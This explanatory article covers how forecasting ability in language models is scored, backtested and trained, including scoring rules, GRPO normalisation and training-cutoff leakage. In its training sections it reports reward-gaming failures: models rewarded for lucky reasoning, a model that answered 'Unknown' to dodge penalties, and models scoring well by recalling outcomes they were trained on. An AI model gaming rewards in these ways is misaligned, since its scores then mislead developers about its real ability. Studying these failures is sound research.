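# Training language models to forecast: why real progress is hard to measure

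## What a forecasting score measures, and how it differs from a test of knowledge

Large language models learn a good deal about the world from the text they are trained on. Researchers also ask them to estimate the probability of future events, whose outcomes no text yet records. These are events that newspapers report, such as elections, central bank decisions, ceasefires and product launches. This practice is usually called judgmental forecasting, to distinguish it from extrapolating numerical series like electricity demand.

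A developer can improve a model's forecasts by improving the scaffold, the program that searches for evidence, prompts the model and combines its answers. The developer can also train the model itself by having it forecast events whose outcomes are already known and adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) towards the forecasts that turned out well. Such training often raises the model's score, but a higher score does not necessarily mean better forecasting. The model may have seen the outcomes, learned patterns specific to one set of questions, read more recent news than its rivals, or been lucky. Distinguishing these from real progress requires understanding what the score measures.

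### One question, from asking to scoring

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, pose this question as of 1 July 2026: will the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter? This is a forecasting question because it has fixed outcomes, Yes and No, and a rule for deciding which one occurred. The rule uses the Office for National Statistics (ONS) release due on 13 August. It specifies the *first* estimate because statisticians revise GDP figures, and the ONS had already scheduled its next updates for 30 September. In the August release, the ONS (2026) put growth at 0.4%, so the answer was No and the question became a resolved question.

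The as-of date is 1 July, and a forecaster may use only information that was public by then. Growth for the quarter that ended on 30 June had already happened, but the forecaster could not use the number because nobody had published it. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the task as a conditional probability, P(Z = 1 | I_t), where Z is the outcome, I_t is the information available before time t, and t comes before the date of resolution.

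A language model's training gives it information up to its training cutoff, the date of the latest text it was trained on. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows a question only if the model's training cutoff is no later than the as-of date and the as-of date is before the resolution. A model with a cutoff in March 2026 may take the GDP question, but a model whose training text runs to September may not, because it could have read the figure of 0.4%. Developers state cutoffs only approximately, so Ma and colleagues treat the stated date as a workable estimate of the real cutoff, not a guarantee.

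A live test of the GDP question would have meant asking a model in early July 2026, recording its answer and waiting for August. A backtest would mean asking the March model today and letting it search only pages published before July. The danger in a backtest is leakage, meaning any path by which information from after the as-of date reaches the forecast.

### Four ways to score a probability

The commonest measure is the Brier score. Let p be the stated probability of Yes, and let y be 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. The score for one question is

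(p − y)²

and a model's overall score is the average over all questions, with lower being better. On the GDP question a model that said 0.3 scores 0.09, and a model that said 0.8 scores 0.64. A model that said 0.5 scores 0.25, as it would have done whatever the ONS announced. For questions with several possible outcomes the squared errors are summed over the outcomes, and the result runs from 0 to 2. Conventions vary, unfortunately. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, halves that sum and reverses its sign, while Wang and colleagues report 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which a constant forecast of 0.5 gets 50 and a perfect forecaster 100.

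The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Higher scores are better here, and the best possible score is 0. The GDP forecast of 0.3 scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, and the forecast of 0.8 scores ln 0.2, or −1.61. A forecaster who had given growth above 0.6% a probability of 1 would have scored minus infinity.

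Accuracy ignores most of the information in a forecast, because it treats any probability of 0.5 or more as a Yes and anything lower as a No. It is the share of questions on which that answer was right.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. It makes sense only for a group of forecasts: of all the events to which a model gives 0.7, about 70% should occur. To measure it, researchers sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability and compute the expected calibration error,

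ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, N the total number, p̄_b the average stated probability in the bin and ȳ_b the share of its questions that resolved Yes.

### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect a better score by stating some probability other than the one it believes. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If an event has true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

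p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The remaining term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probability.

Consider a long run of events that each happen 70% of the time, and three forecasters who always give the same answer.

| Always says | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Accuracy | Calibration error |
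|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.693 | 70% | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.611 | 70% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.765 | 70% | 0.2 |

The forecaster who says 0.7 has the right probability and scores 0.21. Saying 0.9 adds the square of the 0.2 error, which brings the score to 0.25, no better than saying 0.5 every time. Accuracy is 70% in all three rows, so it doesn't reveal the overconfidence, which is why Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept it as a sanity check but never as the main measure. Some plausible-looking scoring rules even reward overconfidence. If the score were the plain distance between p and y instead of its square, the expected error would be 0.42 for the forecaster who says 0.7, 0.34 for the one who says 0.9, and only 0.30 for one who claims certainty.

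Calibration has a different weakness, which is that it does not measure discrimination, meaning whether a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and a question for each, asking whether he will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one question in a hundred resolves Yes. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. But the informed forecast is more useful, and it has a better Brier score (about 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

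### Where the comparison with a knowledge test breaks down

If a model is asked today for the first estimate of UK growth in the second quarter of 2026, the correct answer is 0.4%. The examiner can check that answer before the test begins, the model either gets it right or does not, and full marks are possible. None of this was true of the question asked on 1 July, before the estimate was published.

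Each outcome is a single draw, so a worse forecast can get a better score. If the best possible forecast on 1 July, given everything then public, was 0.3 and the event did not happen, a model that gave 0.3 gets a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). A model that gave 0.05 for bad reasons gets 0.0025, and nobody can rerun August 2026 to show which forecast was better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) makes the same point with a die. The right probability of a six is 1/6, but if a six comes up, that forecast scores 0.69, while a reckless forecast of certainty gets a perfect 0.

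Levy also tried to measure how much this hinders learning, by turning a knowledge test into something like a forecasting test. Levy trained two copies of a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, and rewarded one copy for coming close to the true answer. For the other, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance, drew 100 or 0 accordingly, and rewarded the model based on the draw. A problem whose answer was 30, for example, had a 30% chance of the label 100. After 512 examples, the copy trained on true answers was right about 75% of the time. The copy trained on draws was right about 65% of the time, no better than a control rewarded only for formatting its answers properly. Levy has since added that a flaw in the training algorithm, which other researchers identified later, probably weakens this result. The experiment suggests that models learn slowly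 from single outcomes, but it doesn't show that they learn nothing from them.

Averaging scores over many questions reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always ten percentage points off. When the true probabilities are near 50%, the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of getting the better score after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400.

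By the algebra above, even an ideal forecaster scores the average of p(1 − p). As MacKay stresses, we never know the true probabilities, so we cannot calculate this best possible score. In Wang and colleagues' test of 287 questions, the best model removed only about 31% of the squared error of a constant 0.5 forecast. That would look poor on a knowledge test, but here we cannot tell how much of the remaining 69% any forecaster could have avoided. The best possible score also depends on the questions. If a set has a base rate of 50%, meaning half its questions end in Yes, someone who always forecasts the base rate scores 0.25. If the base rate is 5%, the same strategy scores 0.0475. A raw Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions produced it. A common remedy is to compare the model with a crowd forecast, which combines many people's forecasts, such as the price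 on a prediction market where they bet on the outcome. For the GDP question, a cruder comparison is available. The Resolution Foundation's *Economy slows but doesn't stall as the UK leads the G7* (2026) describes the 0.4% as in line with economists' expectations. That suggests No was the likelier answer by August, but it does not tell us whether the right probability of Yes on 1 July was 0.1 or 0.4.

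Forecasting questions also have no answer when the examiner writes them. Someone has to decide later what happened, and sometimes gets it wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite disputed resolutions on the prediction market Polymarket, and error rates of 1–5% when a language model with a search tool resolved the questions. Even a few wrong labels can make a proper score reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. In a simple model from Paleka and colleagues, true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a fraction η of the labels is flipped at random. A forecaster then gets a better expected log score by keeping every forecast between 2η/(1 + 2η) and 1 − 2η/(1 + 2η). With 5% of labels flipped, the best policy of this kind is to report nothing more extreme than about 9% or 91%, even when the forecaster believes the probability is more extreme.

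A knowledge test becomes less useful when its answers get into training data, but a model that has learned the growth figure does at least know it. A forecasting question no longer tests forecasting at all if the model has read the outcome. Ma and colleagues complain that carefully written questions thus become "single-use items" unless testers can rebuild the conditions of the as-of date. A milder version of the problem affects models that haven't seen the outcome. If two models have cutoffs before 1 July, the one that has read news up to May has an advantage over the one that stops in January. That advantage is legitimate, but it comes from more recent knowledge rather than skill at forecasting.

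Finally, many questions depend on the same events. Wang and colleagues posed all 287 of their questions as of a single day, so one surprise in the summer of 2026 could have changed a group of answers together. The set therefore provides less independent evidence than 287 unrelated questions would.

### Why developers run backtests anyway

Paleka and colleagues call live testing the gold standard and object only that it can take months or years. A developer who changes a prompt or a training setting wants to know the same afternoon whether the change helped. Ma and colleagues ran 27 model configurations three times each on 300 questions that had already resolved, so they could score each of the 24,300 forecasts as soon as it arrived. Because the questions resolved between 12 March and 21 September 2026, a live test on the same set would have lasted half a year, and several of the models would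 have had successors by the time it ended.

Besides being fast, a backtest gives every model the same questions with the same as-of date, even models that did not exist when the questions were open. Live tests held in different months use different questions, so it is hard to tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or the questions.

Language models suit backtests better than people do because their knowledge stops at a roughly known date. A human trader cannot forget Brexit to show what they would have bet in 2016. *Backtesting with LLMs*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose training ended in July 2025. With web access switched off, it can still make a real forecast of the New York mayoral election of November 2025. The usable window is only a few months long, because models cannot forget on request either, and going back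 further means using older and weaker ones. Paleka and colleagues add that the window is narrowing as developers train on more recent text and replace their models sooner. Fewer questions fit into it, and those that do concern events only a short way ahead. FutureSearch relies on backtests for its own development but tells its customers not to trust accuracy figures from benchmarks.

### The general case, and the warning about training

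Paleka and colleagues conclude that forecasting ability is "appreciably harder" to monitor than knowledge of the past or present. They argue that forecasting tests have all the faults of ordinary tests and add their own. Some of these additional faults, chiefly the many forms of leakage, make the result itself untrustworthy. Others make a sound result a poor guide to real-world forecasting, for instance because the questions are unrepresentative or because the top scorer made one bold bet that succeeded.

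The paper does not prove that published claims would shrink if researchers fixed their tests. It also concedes that some faults may not change how models rank, since a question that gives away its answer does so for every model. That defence seems to hold only if all the models exploit the fault equally, and the paper notes that they may not.

That assumption is least safe when a model is trained to forecast. Paleka and colleagues wrote in 2025, when the best systems mostly used general-purpose models without forecasting-specific training, and they warned that adding it would make matters harder. A model that learns from resolved questions also learns what happened. If one training question asks who won an election and a later one asks who won the primaries, the model can answer the second from the first and be rewarded without any foresight. Putting the questions in date order removes this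 shortcut, but the model then reaches each event having already learned from events up to shortly before it. It therefore gets practice at forecasting a few days ahead and very little at forecasting a year ahead.

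## How models are trained on outcomes, and how the reward changes their probabilities

A forecasting model writes some reasoning and then states a probability. Researchers rarely have correct reasoning to train it on, and they do not learn the right probability even after the event. They learn only the outcome once the question resolves, so forecasting-specific training has to use that single Yes or No to adjust the model's weights.

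Earlier work trained models to forecast by imitation. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Halawi and colleagues, in 2024, selected reasoning texts whose forecasts had better Brier scores than a prediction market's combined forecast, and trained a model to write similar texts. This method uses only the successful texts, and it seems likely to favour bold forecasts. If the market's forecast for an event is 70% and the event happens, a text that ends in 95% beats the market whether its reasoning was good or it was just overconfident. Most later work uses reinforcement learning, which gives a numerical reward to each of the model's own forecasts, good or bad.

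### From a resolved question to a change in the weights

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version of the loop in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They took 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they drew a random as-of date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and collected news headlines from before that date. A model with 14 billion weights read the question and the headlines and, in one set-up, wrote four answers, each with its own reasoning and probability. The answers differ because a language model picks each next word partly at random.

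The reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, −(p − y)², so that higher is better. An answer without a readable probability gets −1, the worst possible reward. The training program compares each answer with the others in its group and adjusts the model's weights to make the words of better answers more likely and those of worse answers less likely. This procedure is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and researchers at DeepSeek introduced it for mathematics problems. The outcome never appears in the prompt and influences the model only through the reward.

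The same reward applies to every word of an answer, so if an answer misreads a poll but gives a probability that happens to score well, the update reinforces the misreading too. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, list this among the main obstacles to training forecasters: a model can collect rewards without learning to reason properly, and more easily than in other tasks. Chandak and colleagues raise the same problem with yes-or-no questions, where faulty reasoning gives the right answer about half the time. Xu and colleagues add that a reward based on one realised outcome can teach a model to rationalise outcomes. The hope is that such accidents cancel out over thousands of questions while the effect of good reasoning accumulates.

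More elaborate versions let the model look for its own evidence. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the model GLM-4.5-Air tools for searching a dated news archive, reading whole articles and running calculations. It wrote 16 answers per question and date, and the reward shaped its choice of searches as well as its final probabilities. The model forecast each event as of several dates, so 1,028 resolved events yielded 3,965 training tasks, all scored against the same 1,028 outcomes. On later questions, the full version had a multi-outcome Brier score of 0.626 (lower is better), compared with 0.668 for a control version that saw each event from only one date. The difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed.

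### Why dividing by the spread distorts probabilities

The number that tells the program how strongly to reinforce an answer is its advantage. In the simplest form it is the answer's reward minus the average reward of its group:

A_i = r_i − r̄

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

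Subtracting the average does no harm. Ye and colleagues prove that it leaves the direction of the average update unchanged and only multiplies its size by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of answers in the group. Dividing by σ puts all groups on a common scale and helps keep training stable, but for forecasts it undoes the property that makes a scoring rule proper.

In this example, an event has a true chance of 0.2, and the model's four answers give it probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The second and third columns below show each answer's advantage, before any division, under the two outcomes. The last two columns average over the outcomes, weighting No by 0.8 and Yes by 0.2.

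| Forecast | Advantage if No | Advantage if Yes | Average without division | Average with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.065 | −0.235 | +0.005 | +0.64 |
| 0.2 | +0.035 | −0.065 | **+0.015** | +0.42 |
| 0.3 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 | −0.11 |
| 0.4 | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.025 | −0.94 |

Dividing by the spread of the rewards moves the strongest reinforcement from the honest forecast of 0.2 to a forecast of 0.1. The spread is 0.057 if the answer is No and 0.168 if it is Yes, because a Yes separates the forecasts more sharply and the low ones lose a great deal. These large, rare losses keep a forecaster from shading its probabilities towards zero. Division shrinks them to the size of the small, frequent gains that low forecasts make when the answer is No, so the Yes cases count for only about a third of what they should relative to the No cases.

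Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified this fault for yes-or-no outcomes, and Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of outcomes. Let q(k) be the true chance of outcome k given the evidence that the model has found, and σ_k the spread that the group's rewards would have if k happened. With division, the update pushes the model's reports towards a different set of probabilities:

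q̃(k) = [q(k) / (σ_k + ε)] / Σ_j [q(j) / (σ_j + ε)]

The two sets agree only if all the spreads are equal. For a yes-or-no question the formula becomes simpler. Suppose that the reports cluster tightly around some value p, and ignore ε. A small change in a report alters its Brier reward in proportion to 1 − p if the answer is Yes and to p if it is No, so the two spreads stand in the ratio (1 − p) : p. Written in odds (the chance of Yes divided by the chance of No), the formula then reduces to

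target odds = true odds × currently reported odds

If the true chance is 0.2 and the model already reports 0.2, both odds are 1 to 4. The target is then 1 to 16, or a probability of about 0.06. Once the reports reach that target, the next one is 1 to 64, or about 0.015. Each round multiplies the odds by 1/4, so the reports approach 0. They approach 1 instead for any event with a true chance above one half, and stay the same only if the true chance is exactly one half.

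The formula gives the direction in which training pushes the forecasts, but not how fast they move. It holds for large groups and for the model at one moment, and a real update moves the forecasts only a small part of the way. Ye and colleagues show that with more than two outcomes, division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. It is certain to sharpen the forecast only when the more likely outcomes have the smaller spreads.

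Changing the scoring rule does not help. Bereket and Leskovec derived the effect for the log score, found the same pattern with the Brier score, and conjectured that it holds for all strictly proper rules. The small-spread case supports this conjecture, because every smooth proper rule then gives the same ratio, (1 − p) : p. Leaving out the division fixes the problem.

### The distortion in actual training runs

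Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 made-up questions, split into 20 categories that each had its own known chance of Yes. They trained a minimal model that only chose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. With division, the model ended at 0.01 for every category whose true chance was below one half and at 0.99 for every category above it, as the odds formula predicts. Its calibration error was 0.239, against 0.002 without division. Accuracy was 75% in both cases, because moving a forecast from 0.2 to 0.01 does not change which side of 0.5 it is on.

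They then trained a real language model, with 4 billion weights, to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with division and 0.036 without it, and accuracy was nearly the same. Laboratory results differ from news events, but in both cases the training data contain one outcome per case and no probabilities.

Turtel and colleagues trained a model to forecast world events with standard GRPO, and 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those ranges. A high share of extreme forecasts is not an error in itself, since some Polymarket questions have near-certain answers. But when the model trained with standard GRPO was asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times while meeting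 the French president, it called the probability "extremely low, almost zero" and then answered 0.000, which is an error because it had just described the event as possible.

In that experiment, leaving out the division caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or break off into fragments. Turtel and colleagues therefore added penalties for gibberish, unexpected languages and missing explanations. In a larger run with these penalties and 100,000 additional machine-written questions, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, and garbled text was rarer but still appeared.

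The cleanest comparison on news questions is an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and holds the rest fixed. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without division under each of two rewards, the Brier score and the log score. After 39 training steps, the multi-outcome Brier scores (lower is better) were as follows.

| Reward | With division | Without division | Unusable answers out of 3,188, with and without |
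|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 and 3 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 and 13 |

About half of the gap in the first row comes from unusable answers rather than distorted probabilities. Each unusable answer receives the worst possible score, 2, and the model trained with division produced 118 more of them. The second row doesn't have this problem and shows a gap of the same size. In that row, the model trained with division scored worse than the 0.731 it had scored before any training. When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that both models had answered properly, the probability scores still differed significantly, but accuracy did not. Most of the damage was to calibration and little was to discrimination, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed it.

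According to Levy's later note, this division is also the flaw that weakens the outcome-based experiments in the thesis. One of those experiments failed in a way that the odds formula does not predict. Levy trained models on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles, and the models settled on 50% for every question. Levy attributes this to the noise in single outcomes. A model that learns nothing useful from its rewards can still avoid large losses by always answering 50%.

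### Choosing among proper rewards

Without the division, every proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities on average. Different proper rules can still train different forecasters, because a training run is finite and the rules differ in where on the probability scale they penalize errors most.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 resolved questions under five proper scoring rules and tested each version on 965 other questions. The rules were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two from the "beta" family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the forecast vector, √(p² + (1 − p)²). Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 0.5. They measured discrimination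 with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Reward in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
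| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five trained versions had statistically significantly better Brier scores than the untrained model. For comparison, always forecasting 0.285, the share of test questions that ended in Yes, would have scored 0.204. Beta(8,8) was clearly the weakest reward and hardly improved calibration error. It gives forecasts of 0.05 and 0.15 nearly the same reward, which probably matters a lot when most answers are No.

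The differences among the other four are small, and the main comparison used only one training run per reward. Turtel and colleagues repeated only the log and Brier conditions, with three random starting points each. The reward was also not the only thing that varied, since the wordiest condition produced about seven times as much text as the tersest. The table is good evidence against using a rule that ignores the ends of the scale, but rather weak evidence for choosing between the log and Brier scores.

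Developers may choose between the Brier score and the log score on practical grounds. Mantic, a forecasting company, reports more stable training with the Brier score in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post for Thinking Machines. It suggests the reason is that the Brier score is bounded, whereas a single confident miss can produce an enormous loss under the log score. Developers can cap that loss, but a capped log score is no longer strictly proper. Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when they compute the log score, and they show that a forecaster who thinks an event is less likely than that gets the best expected score by reporting zero.

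Another option is to keep the scoring rule and replace the outcome with something less noisy. Levy took the 512 busiest markets on Polymarket and rewarded small models for matching each market's current price. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, improved its average log score against those prices from −1.66 to −0.42 (higher is better). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic, scored −0.62. A price of 0.30 gives the model far more information than a No does. But the price is the traders' opinion, so a model trained on it learns their mistakes along with their knowledge. Xu and colleagues describe this as trading variance for bias. Levy's test measured agreement with the market, so it cannot show whether the trained models would have predicted events better than the market did.

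### Rewards for questions without listed answers

Many questions have no natural list of outcomes. Chandak and colleagues give the example of asking, ahead of a vote in Ukraine's parliament in July 2025, who would become the country's next prime minister. They trained OpenForecaster 8B, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 such questions, which other language models had written from news articles and then filtered. (The 2026 version of their paper has the title *Curating the Future*.) The model names one answer and states a probability q that it is right. Another language model checks whether the name matches the true answer. The score is

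1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

Chandak and colleagues call this a Brier score too, but it runs from −1 to 1 and higher is better. An answer given a probability of zero scores 0, whether it is right or wrong.

They compared three rewards on a validation set of 207 questions drawn from *The Guardian*. Rewarding only accuracy, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ruined calibration. The model's score fell below zero, so it would have scored higher by stating zero confidence in every answer. This reward doesn't depend on the stated probability, so training does nothing to keep that probability calibrated.

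Rewarding the Brier score alone produced a stranger failure. In about 40% of cases the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero. A little algebra shows why. If a guess has a true chance c of being right and the model reports that chance honestly, its expected reward is

c(1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − c)c² = c²

A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, a guess with a 5% chance has one of 0.0025, and "Unknown" gets 0. On hard questions, looking for a better answer adds almost nothing to the expected reward, so the model stops looking.

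The third reward was the sum of the other two. It raises the expected value of an honest guess to c + c², so the 10% guess is worth 0.11, eleven times its value under the Brier reward alone. The bonus for being right does not depend on the stated probability, so the model still does best by reporting that probability truthfully. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Accuracy was higher than with the Brier reward alone, and the Brier score was equally good. The validation set is small, but the explanation does not depend on it. The explanation applies only to questions where the model has to come up with the answer. For yes-or-no questions, Chandak and colleagues kept the ordinary Brier reward.

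### The headline gains

The table below gives the main result of four training projects. All of them leave out the division by the standard deviation.

| Project | Model trained | Test questions | Metric | Before and after training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket | Brier score, lower is better | 0.215 → 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market price: 0.151 |
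| OpenForecaster 8B (Chandak and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 302 free-form questions from the news, May to August 2025 | Accuracy and free-form Brier score, higher is better | Both rise (final scores appear only in charts); in a smaller run on validation questions, Brier −0.009 → 0.086 | Better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B |
| Mantic (Thinking Machines) | GPT-OSS-120B | Yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, second quarter of 2025 | Metaculus baseline score, higher is better | 38.6 → 45.8 | Constant forecast of 18.8%: 22.3 |
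| AlphaBet (Ye and colleagues) | GLM-4.5-Air | 230 Polymarket events, March to May 2026, mostly with several options | Multi-outcome Brier score, lower is better | 0.731 → 0.626 | Equal chance for every option: 0.771; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |

These projects cannot be ranked by the size of their gains, partly because their scores are on different scales. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 in the first row, and one who spreads probability evenly gets 0.771 in the last. AlphaBet's 0.626 therefore does not mean that its forecasts are three times as bad as those of Turtel and colleagues. AlphaBet uses the multi-outcome score, which is exactly double the ordinary one on a yes-or-no question, and its test has about eight options per question on average.

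Results from different studies remain hard to compare even on a common scale. Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B, as did Turtel and colleagues in their comparison of scoring rules. Mantic reported the Metaculus baseline score, which is a log score rescaled so that a forecast of 50% gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. Converted back to an ordinary log score, Mantic's result is an improvement from −0.426 to −0.376. In the other study, the best version improved from −0.559 to −0.513. The same model therefore scored better in Mantic's test before training than in the other test after training.

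Part of the explanation is that the tournament questions were easier to score well on. A constant forecast near the base rate gets about −0.54 there and about −0.60 on the other set. The evidence also differed, since Mantic's model received the results of a separate research system and had tools for building probability distributions. A copy that Mantic trained without either gained only 3 points instead of 7, so much of a reported gain may depend on the information and tools a model is given. The figure of 0.190 in the first row of the table combines seven forecasts per question. That probably explains little of the improvement, because another trained model, which Turtel and colleagues do not describe as an ensemble, scored 0.192.

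Percentage improvements are no safer to compare. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that training improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The improvement in the first row of the table is 12%. The 27% may still be the smaller achievement, because a model that starts out badly calibrated has more to gain from the same training, and the lowest attainable score differs between question sets.

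A fairer comparison would train one base model with different recipes and test every version on the same questions. Ye and colleagues tried this by rebuilding the OpenForecaster recipe for GLM-4.5-Air. On their own test, retraining worsened the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.765, although accuracy rose slightly. Two mismatches between the recipe and the test may have hurt its score. The recipe teaches a model to state one answer with one probability, so Ye and colleagues had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options. It also trains on articles chosen in advance, whereas the test required the model to search for itself. The retrained model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the original. On FutureX, a set of forecasting questions from other researchers, retraining improved the Brier score from 0.612 to 0.583.

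## Outcomes the base model already knows

Forecasting training starts from a base model already trained on much of the web, and that text may include the outcomes of the test questions. If it also includes the outcomes of the training questions, the reward reinforces recalled answers.

### How an outcome enters the weights

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the example of a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the fourth quarter of 2023. Suppose the as-of date is January 2023 and the model's training text runs to the middle of 2024. Even if the question never appears in that text, the events that settle it also lead journalists to write about layoffs, interest rate cuts and budget gaps. A model trained to predict the next word of those articles learns what happened.

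Some of the text the model trains on states the answer, such as a sentence reporting the recession. Other text may contain later evidence that makes one answer more likely, for instance that unemployment rose all autumn. Both are leakage, because neither was public in January 2023. Most searches for contamination look for copies of the test questions in the training text, so they largely miss both kinds.

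Questions that look recent can also have outcomes the model saw in training. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials will run to completion. A common safeguard is to check the score separately on the trials whose results appeared last. But Claude's training cutoff came after the primary completion date of all the trials in the test, and GPT-5.5's came after that of all except one. The models could also name most of the trials by their registry identifiers, even in the newest group.

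### Why a stated cutoff is a weak guarantee

A backtest normally avoids testing a model on outcomes it already knows by using only events after the model's training cutoff. But as Paleka and colleagues point out, developers publish that date to tell users when the model's answers become unreliable, not to support backtests. The date may cover only pretraining, while the human ratings that developers use to refine the model come from later months. Some developers, such as Mistral, give no date.

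Researchers can also estimate a model's cutoff by asking it about dated facts and finding the month after which its answers get worse. *FinCutBench* (2026) does this with financial knowledge, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) does it with time-sensitive facts in general. *Re-Search* (2026) cites estimates from an audit by Jia. The measured cutoffs often differ from the official ones.

| Model | Date from the developer | Date measured from answers |
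|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 for "reliable knowledge", July 2025 for training data | February 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | June or July 2024 (the two papers that cite it differ) | September 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About May 2025 | July 2025 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | December 2024 |

A backtest needs to start after the last date in the training text, which can be later than the month when knowledge becomes thin. A researcher who trusted Haiku 4.5's measured boundary and started testing in March 2025 would include five months that the training data cover. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more worrying because its answers suggest knowledge from after its official cutoff. *FinCutBench* similarly describes OpenAI's official dates as conservative compared with its measurements, which seems to mean that the models were trained on later events than the dates imply. Asking a model for its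 cutoff does not help much. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

A model may also fail to report an outcome it learned in training. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which officials had announced only a week before the meeting. Newspapers had been discussing a possible visit since October, so the model could have guessed the date, and Paleka and colleagues concede that the result doesn't prove leakage.

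The date a developer releases the weights is a firmer bound, because weights that nobody changes afterwards cannot contain information about later events. The software around the model can still supply that information. For example, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

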